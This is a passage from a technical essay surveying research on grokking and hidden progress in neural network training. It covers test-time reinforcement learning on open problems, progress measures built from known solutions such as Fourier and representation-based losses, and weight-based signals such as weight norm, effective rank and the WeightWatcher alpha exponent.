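When every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so the update rule has nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a graded reward, the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward leveled off after about 100 steps, with almost no programs passing every test. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

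Sun and colleagues call this grokking, although their model was still failing its training puzzles throughout the plateau. The plateau was also more informative than the average suggests. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced at least one correct program in about half of the steps. When Sun and colleagues saved the successful attempts and added them to later ones at the same puzzle, the jump came sooner. That could only work if some attempts succeeded during the plateau, so counting successes would have given an observer some information before the jump.

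This would not help with a single unsolved problem. Sun and colleagues trained on 742 related puzzles, so a lucky success on one could improve the model's chances on the others. With one problem and a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt gets zero reward until one succeeds and the problem is solved. Reinforcement learning therefore has no signal during the period someone would want to monitor. Dynamic evaluation avoids this because its gradient comes from the problem's text, but that also means the gradient does not depend on how good the model's attempts are.

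### One problem with a graded score

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* comes closer to Gwern's setting, because it trains a model on one open problem at a time. It applies its new method, TTT-Discover, to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 attempts and then takes one gradient step, which changes a small adapter attached to the model. A run costs about $500. Every attempt contains code, and every valid attempt gets a numerical score. The score depends on speed for a program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU), and on how tight a bound the attempt proves for a mathematical inequality.

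The training rule concentrates on the best attempts, because one excellent solution is worth more here than a good average. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model, it reinforces attempt $i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta R_j}} - 1$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's score, $N$ is the number of attempts in the group and $\beta$ sets how strongly the rule favors the top. Suppose three attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.55, with $\beta = 20$. The best attempt gets +0.90 and the others get −0.30 each. The method adjusts $\beta$ during training so that small improvements still count when larger ones have become rare. But if all four attempts score the same, each gets zero, exactly as in the pass-or-fail case.

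The main comparison is with 25,600 independent attempts by the original model, as many as a full run produces. The earlier records come from people or from other AI systems.

| Problem | Earlier record | Best of 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
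| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

These are real solutions to open problems, and training coincided with large gains over sampling alone. But TTT-Discover also starts new attempts from the best earlier ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the weights. A frozen model that reused earlier solutions in a similar way did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems, but many of its attempts ran out of space before finishing.

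The score measured progress. On the GPU problem, the distribution of scores improved visibly between the first and last steps. The methods used in the attempts also changed. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the model started with gradient-based optimization, moved to linear programming as the bound fell from about 1.510 to 1.504, and then focused on the few constraints that mattered most. Someone could have followed these changes by reading the attempts, without looking at the weights.

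These runs are limited evidence about hidden learning because none of the learning in them was hidden. They lasted 50 steps rather than thousands, and used problems where a poor solution is easy to write and score. The GPU runs, for instance, began from working but slow programs. Many open questions in mathematics have no such starting point.

None of these experiments tests dynamic grokking. Gwern maintains a "dynamic evaluation (NN)" directory of related work, with entries as recent as 2026, and no title in it describes such a test. The closest may be a 2019 entry by Wu on "the hardest Go problem in the world", but a Go program can generate fresh positions and results by playing against itself. Goedecke observed that Gwern's essay had received little public attention, apart from one online thread with twelve comments, so the lack of a test may be due more to low interest than to any difficulty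 in running one.

### When signals from outside the model fail

Someone running the loop could use three kinds of outside evidence: a graded score on the problem, performance on easier variants of it, and performance on related questions with known answers. All three take less work to interpret than the model's weights, but each can be uninformative or misleading.

A graded score gives no information about progress when every attempt gets the same score. It can also improve without training reaching its goal. Sun and colleagues tried their warm-up on a harder family of factory puzzles. The share of tests passed rose modestly and leveled off, but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. Partial credit often rewards shortcuts. A program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct, but a correct program may need an entirely different design. The second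 autocorrelation inequality is a milder case, in which training raised the score well above what sampling had achieved but not past the existing record.

Proofs are harder to grade than programs because a proof checker that accepts or rejects a complete proof gives no partial score. Sun and colleagues suggest step-by-step checkers and scoring rubrics for mathematics, but a long series of valid steps can still lead away from the proof.

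A model that never solves a hard problem may still solve easier variants of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, trains on generated variants of the statement it has to prove. A variant is a useful signal only if the model solves it sometimes but not always. There is no room to improve on a variant it always solves, and one it never solves is as uninformative as the original problem.

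Choosing variants by difficulty alone isn't enough. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic factory puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally hard for existing models. After training on the family that involved matching patterns in the tape, the model went on to master the target puzzles, which also require finding a pattern. After training on the other family, which involved reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold, the model's success rate on the target stayed low. Knowing which variants share an unsolved problem's structure means already knowing a good deal about its solution.

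A model that learns to solve easy variants may also still fail on the target problem. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using basic versions of six types of problem. It then solved 50 to 75% of slightly harder versions but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It still solved almost none of the cases with special starting positions that make the motion repeat perfectly. Those cases need a new idea, and most problems worth thousands of training steps presumably do too.

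The easiest signal to obtain is the model's score on related questions with known answers. A developer could give the model a fixed mathematics test every hundred steps and watch for a rise. But the score can rise for reasons unrelated to the target problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model on one problem so difficult that it almost never earned a reward, and its MATH500 score still rose by 9 points. Training on a problem with an incorrect stored answer raised the score by 18 points. When they removed the reward and trained the model only to produce more varied text, the score rose by 27 points.

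Picking test questions from the same field does not fix this. Training on a number theory problem brought the model to 66% on number theory questions, while training on a precalculus problem brought it to 82%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A rising test score therefore shows that training has improved the model in some way, but not that the model is closer to solving the training problem.

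A control run would make such a score more informative. The developer could train a second copy of the model for just as long on a different problem, then subtract the second copy's improvement from the first's. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the sail problem's answer with 929725, a number the model had no reason to produce. The model's MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the usual answer, so only about 10 of the 39 points gained with the usual answer depended on rewarding a sensible answer. On an unsolved problem with a pass-or-fail reward, no attempt would receive a reward, so the model would not gain those 10 points.

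## Measures built from a known solution

A model's weights and activations might show whether it is learning when outside evidence cannot. The most direct way to use them is to check how much of a solution has formed, given knowledge of what that solution looks like inside a network. A progress measure is a number that changes gradually as a general solution forms, so it can show progress before performance changes. The earliest progress measures for plateaus like these came from toy tasks with fully understood solutions. They give the clearest evidence that a network can make progress during a plateau, but they require knowing the solution in advance, which nobody does for an unsolved problem.

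### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The idea goes back to Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, who trained networks on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of $n$ entries, all either +1 or −1. A hidden set $S$ of $k$ positions determines the label, which is the product of the entries at those positions:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The network sees random strings with their labels and has to work out which positions determine the label. When three positions matter, the task is hard because a guess that gets two of them right predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, no better than a guess that gets all three wrong. With 50 positions there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and accuracy doesn't show which ones are nearly right.

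Networks learn the task anyway. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network designs on strings of 10 to 30 entries with two to four relevant positions. With a suitable step size, every design solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most designs, the error rate stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. These networks saw new examples at every step, so memorization cannot explain the plateau. Barak and colleagues also saw grokking when they limited the number of examples.

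One explanation for the plateau is that training searches blindly until it happens upon the hidden positions, much as Millidge suggested for grokking. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject it:

- A blind search that tests one set per step is more likely to succeed at the first step than at any later one. In a million runs, none succeeded far ahead of the typical time.
- Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples finished at similar times. Luck during training therefore mattered less than the starting point.
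- On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$ that depended on $k$. A blind search through the weights would take a time exponential in $n$.
- Adding neurons eventually stopped helping, although more neurons should speed up a search by trying more possibilities at once.

The alternative is that training strengthens the right positions a little at each step. To see how it could, take a single neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all strings, the gradient on weight $i$ is

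$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \, x_i \, h(x)\,]$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 if the entries of $x$ sum to zero or more and 0 otherwise. If position $i$ is in $S$, multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ cancels that entry, because $x_i^2 = 1$, and leaves a product of $k-1$ entries. If it is not in $S$, the result is a product of $k+1$ entries. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly $h$ correlates with these products. Such correlations are the Fourier coefficients of $h$, written $\hat{h}$. The function has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ at $S$ if

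$$|\hat{h}(S^-)| \geq |\hat{h}(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ made by removing one position from $S$ and every set $S^+$ made by adding one. When there is a gap, the relevant weights have the largest gradients.

For example, consider strings of five entries in which the first two positions determine the label. Averaged over all 32 strings, the gradient is −3/16 on each of the first two weights and +1/16 on each of the other three, a gap of 1/8 in magnitude. Gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so the first step raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest. The gradient distinguishes the relevant positions even though a single neuron of this type cannot compute the label. In longer strings the gap is much smaller, so it takes many more examples to tell the relevant positions from the noise.

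Barak and colleagues also analyzed a simplified network in which accuracy lags far behind this strengthening. The network divides the input into $k$ groups with one relevant position in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. In an idealized run with infinitely small steps, only the relevant weights change. Suppose $k = 3$ and every weight starts at 1. Each relevant weight $v$ then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so

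$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

If each group also contains 100 irrelevant positions, they add noise with a typical size of 10 to the group's sum. The accuracy is then roughly as follows.

| Time elapsed | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 93% |

Halfway through the run, the relevant weights have doubled, but nobody could detect this from a reasonable number of test examples. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, the network's error rate is at least 49% for nearly the whole run.

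The proofs cover only some of the trained networks. The theorem for ordinary two-layer networks requires special starting weights and enough examples per step that the relevant positions stand out after a single update. It does not explain the long plateaus in runs with few examples per step, where the evidence is experimental.

Barak and colleagues used the term "progress measure" for a number that depends on the state of training and helps to predict when a run will succeed. They tracked the Fourier gap directly, which requires knowing the hidden positions. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start,

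$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

which does not. This number grew during the plateau, and its curve looked different when the network trained on noise. On an unfamiliar task, though, weights can move for reasons that have nothing to do with progress, such as the rounding errors described earlier. Barak and colleagues had a reason to trust weight movement on sparse parity because they had worked out what the gradient does there.

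### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues instead began by analyzing the weights of their trained addition network to work out what it had learned, then built progress measures from the result.

The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $\phi_a = w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Counting from 0 to 113 thus takes the angle around the circle exactly $k$ times. Adding 113 to a number does not change its position on the circle, so the network gets the remainder without a separate division step. The first layer stores each angle as its cosine and sine. The middle of the network multiplies these values together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

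$$\cos(\phi_a + \phi_b) = \cos\phi_a \cos\phi_b - \sin\phi_a \sin\phi_b$$
$$\sin(\phi_a + \phi_b) = \sin\phi_a \cos\phi_b + \cos\phi_a \sin\phi_b$$

The last layer compares this angle with the angle $\phi_c$ of each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\phi_a + \phi_b - \phi_c) = \cos(\phi_a + \phi_b)\cos\phi_c + \sin(\phi_a + \phi_b)\sin\phi_c$$

The cosine is 1, its maximum, when $c$ is the right answer, because the two angles then match. The logit for $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

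Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 becomes an angle of 140.2° (after removing whole turns) and 50 becomes 70.1°. The first identity gives

$$(-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$$

which is the cosine of 210.3°, the sum of the two angles. The number 37 also has an angle of 210.3° at this frequency, so it gets a score of 1.

However, the number 45 comes very close. Its angle at frequency 14 is 207.1°, about 3° away, and its score is 0.998. The network separates such near misses from the correct answer by using more than one frequency. Nanda and colleagues found five in their main network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Three of them, weighted equally here, are enough to show the effect.

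| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

At frequency 35, the number 45 is almost opposite 37 on the circle. The number 53 scores well at two frequencies but not at the third. Only the right answer gets the highest score at all three.

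Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies, and they checked in several ways that the network relies on them. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest was noise that slightly hurt the network's performance.

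### Restricted and excluded loss

The last two checks can be repeated at any point in training, and they became the two progress measures. For each possible answer, the logits form a table with one entry for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs. A Fourier transform splits such a table into waves of different frequencies. Let $K$ be the part of the logits that consists of waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and let $o$ be the full logits. Leaving aside a constant term, which both measures keep,

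$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \ell(K) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = \ell_{\text{train}}(o - K)$$

Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the key frequencies. It falls as the rotation method starts to work. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums when it can't use those frequencies. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern and spread across many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect a network that has only memorized. A network that uses rotation to answer its training sums should do much worse without the key frequencies.

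Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases according to these measures.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Circuit formation is the phase that matters for detecting hidden learning. Excluded loss rose during this phase, which shows that the network was coming to depend on the rotation method for training sums it already got right. Someone who knew the key frequencies could have seen the rise thousands of steps before held-out loss dropped.

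Nanda and colleagues plotted one run without weight decay. It never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise. Someone running Gwern's loop would want this contrast between a run that is learning and one that is stuck, but one plotted run is not enough to establish a false alarm rate.

The measures also gave no date for the improvement. In five runs that differed only in their random starting point, memorization was complete by about step 1,400 every time, yet the later phases began and ended at different steps. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when the sudden improvement will come. (A later section covers a test of both losses as advance signals.)

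### What someone has to know beforehand

Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies to compute either loss, and they got them from the finished network. They applied a Fourier transform to the weights that lead from the middle layer to the logits and noted which frequencies stood out. They went back to the earlier checkpoints only after identifying these frequencies.

The frequencies from one run are of little use in another. The other four networks used these:

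- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

Two of the four runs share no frequencies with the main network, and the other two share one each. A restricted loss based on the main network's frequencies could therefore have missed most or all of the progress in these runs, even though the design and task were the same. A run that never generalizes also leaves no finished solution to read frequencies from.

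In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. They add that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behavior is retrospective in this sense.

Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that doesn't need a finished run. The modulus 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies, so one can compute the excluded loss for each and take the highest. They report broadly similar curves. Someone could use this version to monitor a new addition run in progress, including one that never generalizes. But they would still have to know that networks solve modular addition with waves, which researchers learned by examining the internals of finished networks.

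Sparse parity allows a similar shortcut. If there is a Fourier gap and enough examples to estimate the gradient accurately, an observer who knows only that the label is a product of $k$ input entries can find the hidden positions from the gradient's $k$ largest entries before the network's accuracy improves. But if the labels contain no errors, the same observer could find the positions quickly without the network by using Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Likewise, anyone who understands the rotation method well enough to build a measure from it can already add modulo 113.

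This objection is close to decisive for a problem that nobody has solved. Suppose a model has trained for 3,000 steps on an open conjecture without finding a proof. A counterpart to restricted loss would have to keep only the parts of the model that produce the proof, but nobody knows which parts those will be. The calculation for addition also used the network's logits on every possible pair of inputs, whereas an open conjecture is a single problem with an endless range of possible answers. If the model eventually found a proof, researchers could try to work out how and search the saved checkpoints for the first signs of the mechanism. That might be valuable science, but it would come too late to help anyone decide at step 3,000 whether to continue training.

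A measure taken from a problem the model has already solved might work instead, if the new solution uses the same internal parts. How far such measures transfer to other problems is partly an empirical question, and a family of related toy tasks offers some evidence.

### From addition to shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to finite groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. Addition modulo 113 is one example, and the 120 ways of reordering five objects are another. In the second case, the network is given two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in succession. Unlike in addition, the order of the two matters.

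A Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 112 has no meaning for shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues replaced it with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes groups by means of matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the operations:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

The network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix for "do $ab$, then undo $c$":

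$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\,\rho(ab\,c^{-1})$$

If $c$ is the right answer, the two cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is $2\cos(\phi_a + \phi_b - \phi_c)$. The method Nanda and colleagues found is therefore one case of a more general one, and each of their frequencies is one representation.

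Chughtai and colleagues rebuilt restricted and excluded loss for the shuffles, using representations instead of the frequencies used in the earlier work. The same three phases appeared, and restricted loss again began to fall before the network generalized. They also found the method in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, so one analysis can cover a whole family of tasks.

Within the family, however, the details varied. The shuffles have six representations that a network can usefully learn. Across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting point, networks varied in which ones they learned, how many, and sometimes in what order. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that studying one network is not enough to understand how others behave on the same task.

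The choice matters in their main network, which learned two representations, one after about 250 passes through the data and the other after about 50,000. The early one only records whether a shuffle is odd or even, which narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. Removing it from the finished network's logits raised the loss to 0.0006, while removing the late one raised it to 7.23. Someone who tracked only the early representation would have seen it form nearly 50,000 passes before the one that mainly accounts for the finished network's low loss.

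Researchers need a new theory for tasks outside the family, as they did for sparse parity. Nanda and colleagues also produced grokking on three other tasks, including five-digit addition learned from 700 examples, but they showed only the training and held-out losses for these. The rotation analysis gave them no restricted loss for carrying digits, and it gives even less guidance about which parts of a language model to keep or remove while the model works on a conjecture.

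### What the measures are still good for

Nanda and colleagues largely accept the objection. They describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task and call for measures that do not depend on the task. One can defend their work on the grounds that it was never meant to produce a ready-made method for detecting hidden learning.

This work established that hidden progress exists, so hidden learning could also occur in a large model. In modular addition, restricted and excluded loss are evidence against Millidge's explanation that the network wanders randomly until it finds the solution. The sparse parity experiments are evidence that training on that task isn't a blind search.

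The toy tasks have known solutions, so they can also be used to check more general measures. Nanda and colleagues proposed using small, well-understood networks as a testing ground, and others have since done so. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) describe restricted loss and related measures as task-specific and try to replace them with measures that require only the examples and their labels. They tested the new measures on modular addition, the shuffling of five objects and sparse parity because researchers already know how networks solve all three. They report that the network's internal representation of the inputs improves gradually before grokking, consistent with results from the earlier measures.

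Such a test is more useful for ruling out measures than for confirming them. If a proposed measure stays flat while the circuit forms in the addition network, it fails to detect known progress. A measure that passes has worked on small, exact tasks with a complete table of answers, but like the refit test of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, it may still fail on another network. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking experiments transfer to large-scale training of language models.

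## Measures computed from the weights

A general solution may also be detectable from the weights, even by someone who doesn't know how it works. It may need smaller weights than a memorized solution, use fewer directions in each weight matrix, or lie in a flatter region of the loss. Researchers have tried to measure these properties with the weight norm, the effective rank, the exponent alpha and the local learning coefficient. Someone running Gwern's loop could in principle compute all four, since the local learning coefficient requires a checkpoint and the training data, and the others require only the checkpoint.

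### Weight norm

The weight norm is the size of all the weights taken together:

$$\lVert\theta\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

In a typical run with weight decay, the weight norm rises while the network memorizes, because gradient updates enlarge the weights faster than weight decay shrinks them. Once the network fits its training data, the gradient updates become small and the norm falls. If weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction $s$ per step and nothing offsets it, the norm after $t$ steps is $(1-s)^t$ times its starting value.

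Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, built a theory of the plateau on this. They argue that a memorizing solution has a larger norm than a general one, and that the wait is the time weight decay needs to close the gap:

$$T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{s}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2}$$

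In the experiments, the squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large after memorization as after generalization. If weight decay alone shrank the weights by 0.1% per step, a 7.5-fold reduction in the squared norm would take about 1,000 steps and a 28.5-fold reduction about 1,700. Once the network had finished memorizing, a rule derived from the law predicted how long generalization would take, with an average error of 35% over 60 runs.

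Someone running Gwern's loop would want this forecast, but the formula includes the norm of the general solution, which nobody knows for an unsolved problem. The formula also predicts how long the wait will be only if the network is going to generalize, and nobody running the loop knows that in advance.

A second preprint from the same group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), found that networks learning addition modulo 59 generalized when their weight norm had fallen to about 55, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the sums. The norm at generalization ranged from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97, so a threshold for detecting generalization on one task would be wrong for another. It also rose from 49 to 63 as weight decay became weaker.

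They then tested whether the norm itself matters. After every step, they rescaled the weights to keep the norm at a fixed multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at generalization. The networks generalized at whatever norm they were held at, so grokking in these networks did not require a particular norm, but the time they took grew roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$ for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.15. Holding the norm 10% higher therefore about doubled the time to generalize. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

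That link changed when the group added layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size. Large language models generally include some version of it. With layer normalization, a layer's weights can grow or shrink with little effect on what the network computes. Only the norm of the output layer still settled near a consistent value when the network generalized.

Without weight decay, the norm can rise throughout training. Prakash and Martin (2026, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*) trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, and it grokked while its norm increased. Mehendale and Chopra (2026, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*) trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. Without weight decay, it grokked at about step 12,700, close to when it grokked with weight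 decay. The norm of its first layer then rose from 731 at step 20,000 to 1,252 at step 100,000. With a little weight decay, the norm still rose to 1,043.

A network can therefore generalize without a falling weight norm, and a falling norm is poor evidence that it will generalize. In a transformer that Mehendale and Chopra trained with stronger weight decay, the initial weights shrank to 2% of their size within 4,000 steps, both in runs that grokked and in runs that did not. The heavy weight decay in the "sleep" step of Gwern's loop would also lower the norm whether or not the model is learning.

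### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a weight matrix makes substantial use of. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are those amounts. To compute the effective rank, one divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread:

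$$\hat\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad\qquad \text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\sigma_i \ln \hat\sigma_i\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.2, because one direction dominates but the other three still contribute. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change its effective rank, so effective rank is not just another measure of the weight norm.

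We can expect it to fall when an addition network groks, because memorized answers spread over many directions, while the rotation method needs only two per frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A network that uses four frequencies could work with about eight directions.

Earlier work found that effective rank falls around the time of grokking, but did not establish whether the fall comes first. Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, saving a checkpoint every 250 steps. Of these models, 29 grokked within 25,000 steps. The remaining one, and six additional models trained with weaker weight decay, memorized the training sums without generalizing.

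Early in training, as weight decay removed the random initial weights, the effective rank of the matrix that Mehendale and Chopra studied most closely, in the middle of the network, fell to about 60% of its starting value in every run. This fall was not a reliable sign of learning, because it also occurred in the seven runs that never grokked. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured only what happened after step 4,000.

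After that point, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in those that did not. Every network had memorized its training sums by step 250, but onset, defined here as 95% held-out accuracy, came anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after onset on average, however late onset was. The fall began about 1,900 steps before onset, when held-out accuracy had already reached 34% on average. In 28 of the 29 runs, it began only after held-out accuracy had passed 10%.

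In Gwern's setting, a measure that only changes along with held-out accuracy could still be somewhat useful, because it could indicate that a model has generalized when no test can. But it would not help much with the decision at step 3,000, because a model that had begun to generalize might also have begun to write correct solutions, which a verifier would find directly.

Effective rank was a worse indicator in the network with one hidden layer. It rose slightly during memorization, from 114.6 to about 116 out of a possible 128, and stayed there while the network grokked. It began to fall only about 6,400 steps after onset, and had fallen 10% by the end of the run. Even that fall depended on a small constant in the optimizer. When Mehendale and Chopra continued training networks that had already generalized, using a larger value for the constant, effective rank rose.

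For each matrix, they also counted the fewest leading directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. In the transformer, this count fell from between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix, to between 11 and 17 over the 3,000 steps before onset. They call this drop subspace crystallization. For most matrices it was half complete about 850 steps before onset, when held-out accuracy was about 60%. Restricted loss, which is built from the known solution, reached its halfway point earlier, about 2,000 steps before onset. The network with one hidden layer showed no crystallization when trained on squared error.

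### Signature or cause

If a fall in rank caused grokking, forcing the rank down in advance should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, $W = AB$. The rank of $W$ cannot exceed $r$, the inner dimension that $A$ and $B$ share.

Splitting a matrix in two changes how it trains even without a rank limit, so Mehendale and Chopra compared each limit with a split matrix that had no limit. In the network with one hidden layer, the split alone moved onset from about step 12,500 to step 1,700, and limiting the rank to 32 then delayed it to about step 4,100. The rank-limited network therefore grokked about three times sooner than the original, even though the limit itself slowed grokking. In the transformer, they limited either the input weights of the middle layers or the embedding, the matrix that turns each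 number into a list of values.

| Rank limit | Input weights limited: runs that grokked | Average onset | Embedding limited: runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution used about 13 directions of the input weights and 8 of the embedding, so most of these limits left enough room for it. Yet limiting the input weights did not reliably speed up grokking, and 15 of the 20 runs with a limited embedding failed to grok. With only five runs per setting, the details are uncertain. For example, four of the five runs grokked with the embedding limited to 24 directions, but oddly only one did with the looser limit of 32. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the fall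 in rank is a sign of grokking and not its cause.

Even if low rank does not produce the general solution, it can still be a useful sign of one. But it can also occur without one, as it did in these experiments. The limited matrices all ended with an effective rank of 8 to 12, much like the matrices without a limit, yet many of the networks with limited matrices never generalized. A monitor that treated low effective rank as a sign of success would have given a false positive in those runs.

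Another measure is a score for how closely the weights resemble pure waves, as they do in the rotation method. The score rose before onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that did not grok, so a rise did not distinguish the two groups.

### The exponent alpha and late collapse

WeightWatcher is an open-source program that judges a network from its weights alone. Its main score, alpha, describes the largest singular values in a layer. For a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows, the program computes the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of $W^\top W / N$, which are the squared singular values divided by $N$. It then fits a power law to the upper end of their distribution:

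$$\rho(\mu) \propto \mu^{-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \alpha \approx 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\mu_i/\mu_{\min})}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of eigenvalues, $\mu_{\min}$ is the point where the fit begins, and $n$ is the number of eigenvalues above it. The number of eigenvalues above $2\mu$ is an eighth of the number above $\mu$ when alpha is 4, and half when alpha is 2. A low alpha therefore means that a few directions are far stronger than the rest. The estimated alpha depends heavily on $\mu_{\min}$, which the program sets to the value that gives the best fit.

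According to the theory behind the tool, an alpha above 5 or 6 indicates a nearly random layer, an alpha of 2 is ideal, and an alpha below 2 indicates overfitting. If those values held for every network, alpha would have an advantage over the weight norm and effective rank, because researchers could decide which values count as learning without needing earlier runs.

Prakash and Martin tested alpha on the MNIST network in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and again in a longer 2026 paper. They trained the network for ten million steps, far longer than grokking experiments usually run. Held-out accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They named this anti-grokking. It differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted, because the dataset stayed the same and the network had no weight decay. The network also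 used 64-bit arithmetic and a squared-error loss, so Softmax Collapse cannot explain it. The 2026 paper describes a collapse "to chance", which would be 10% for ten digits, but its MNIST plot shows accuracy falling to about 50%.

The average readings at the end of each phase were as follows.

| Phase | Steps | Alpha, first layer | Alpha, second layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 100,000 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
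| Generalization | 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
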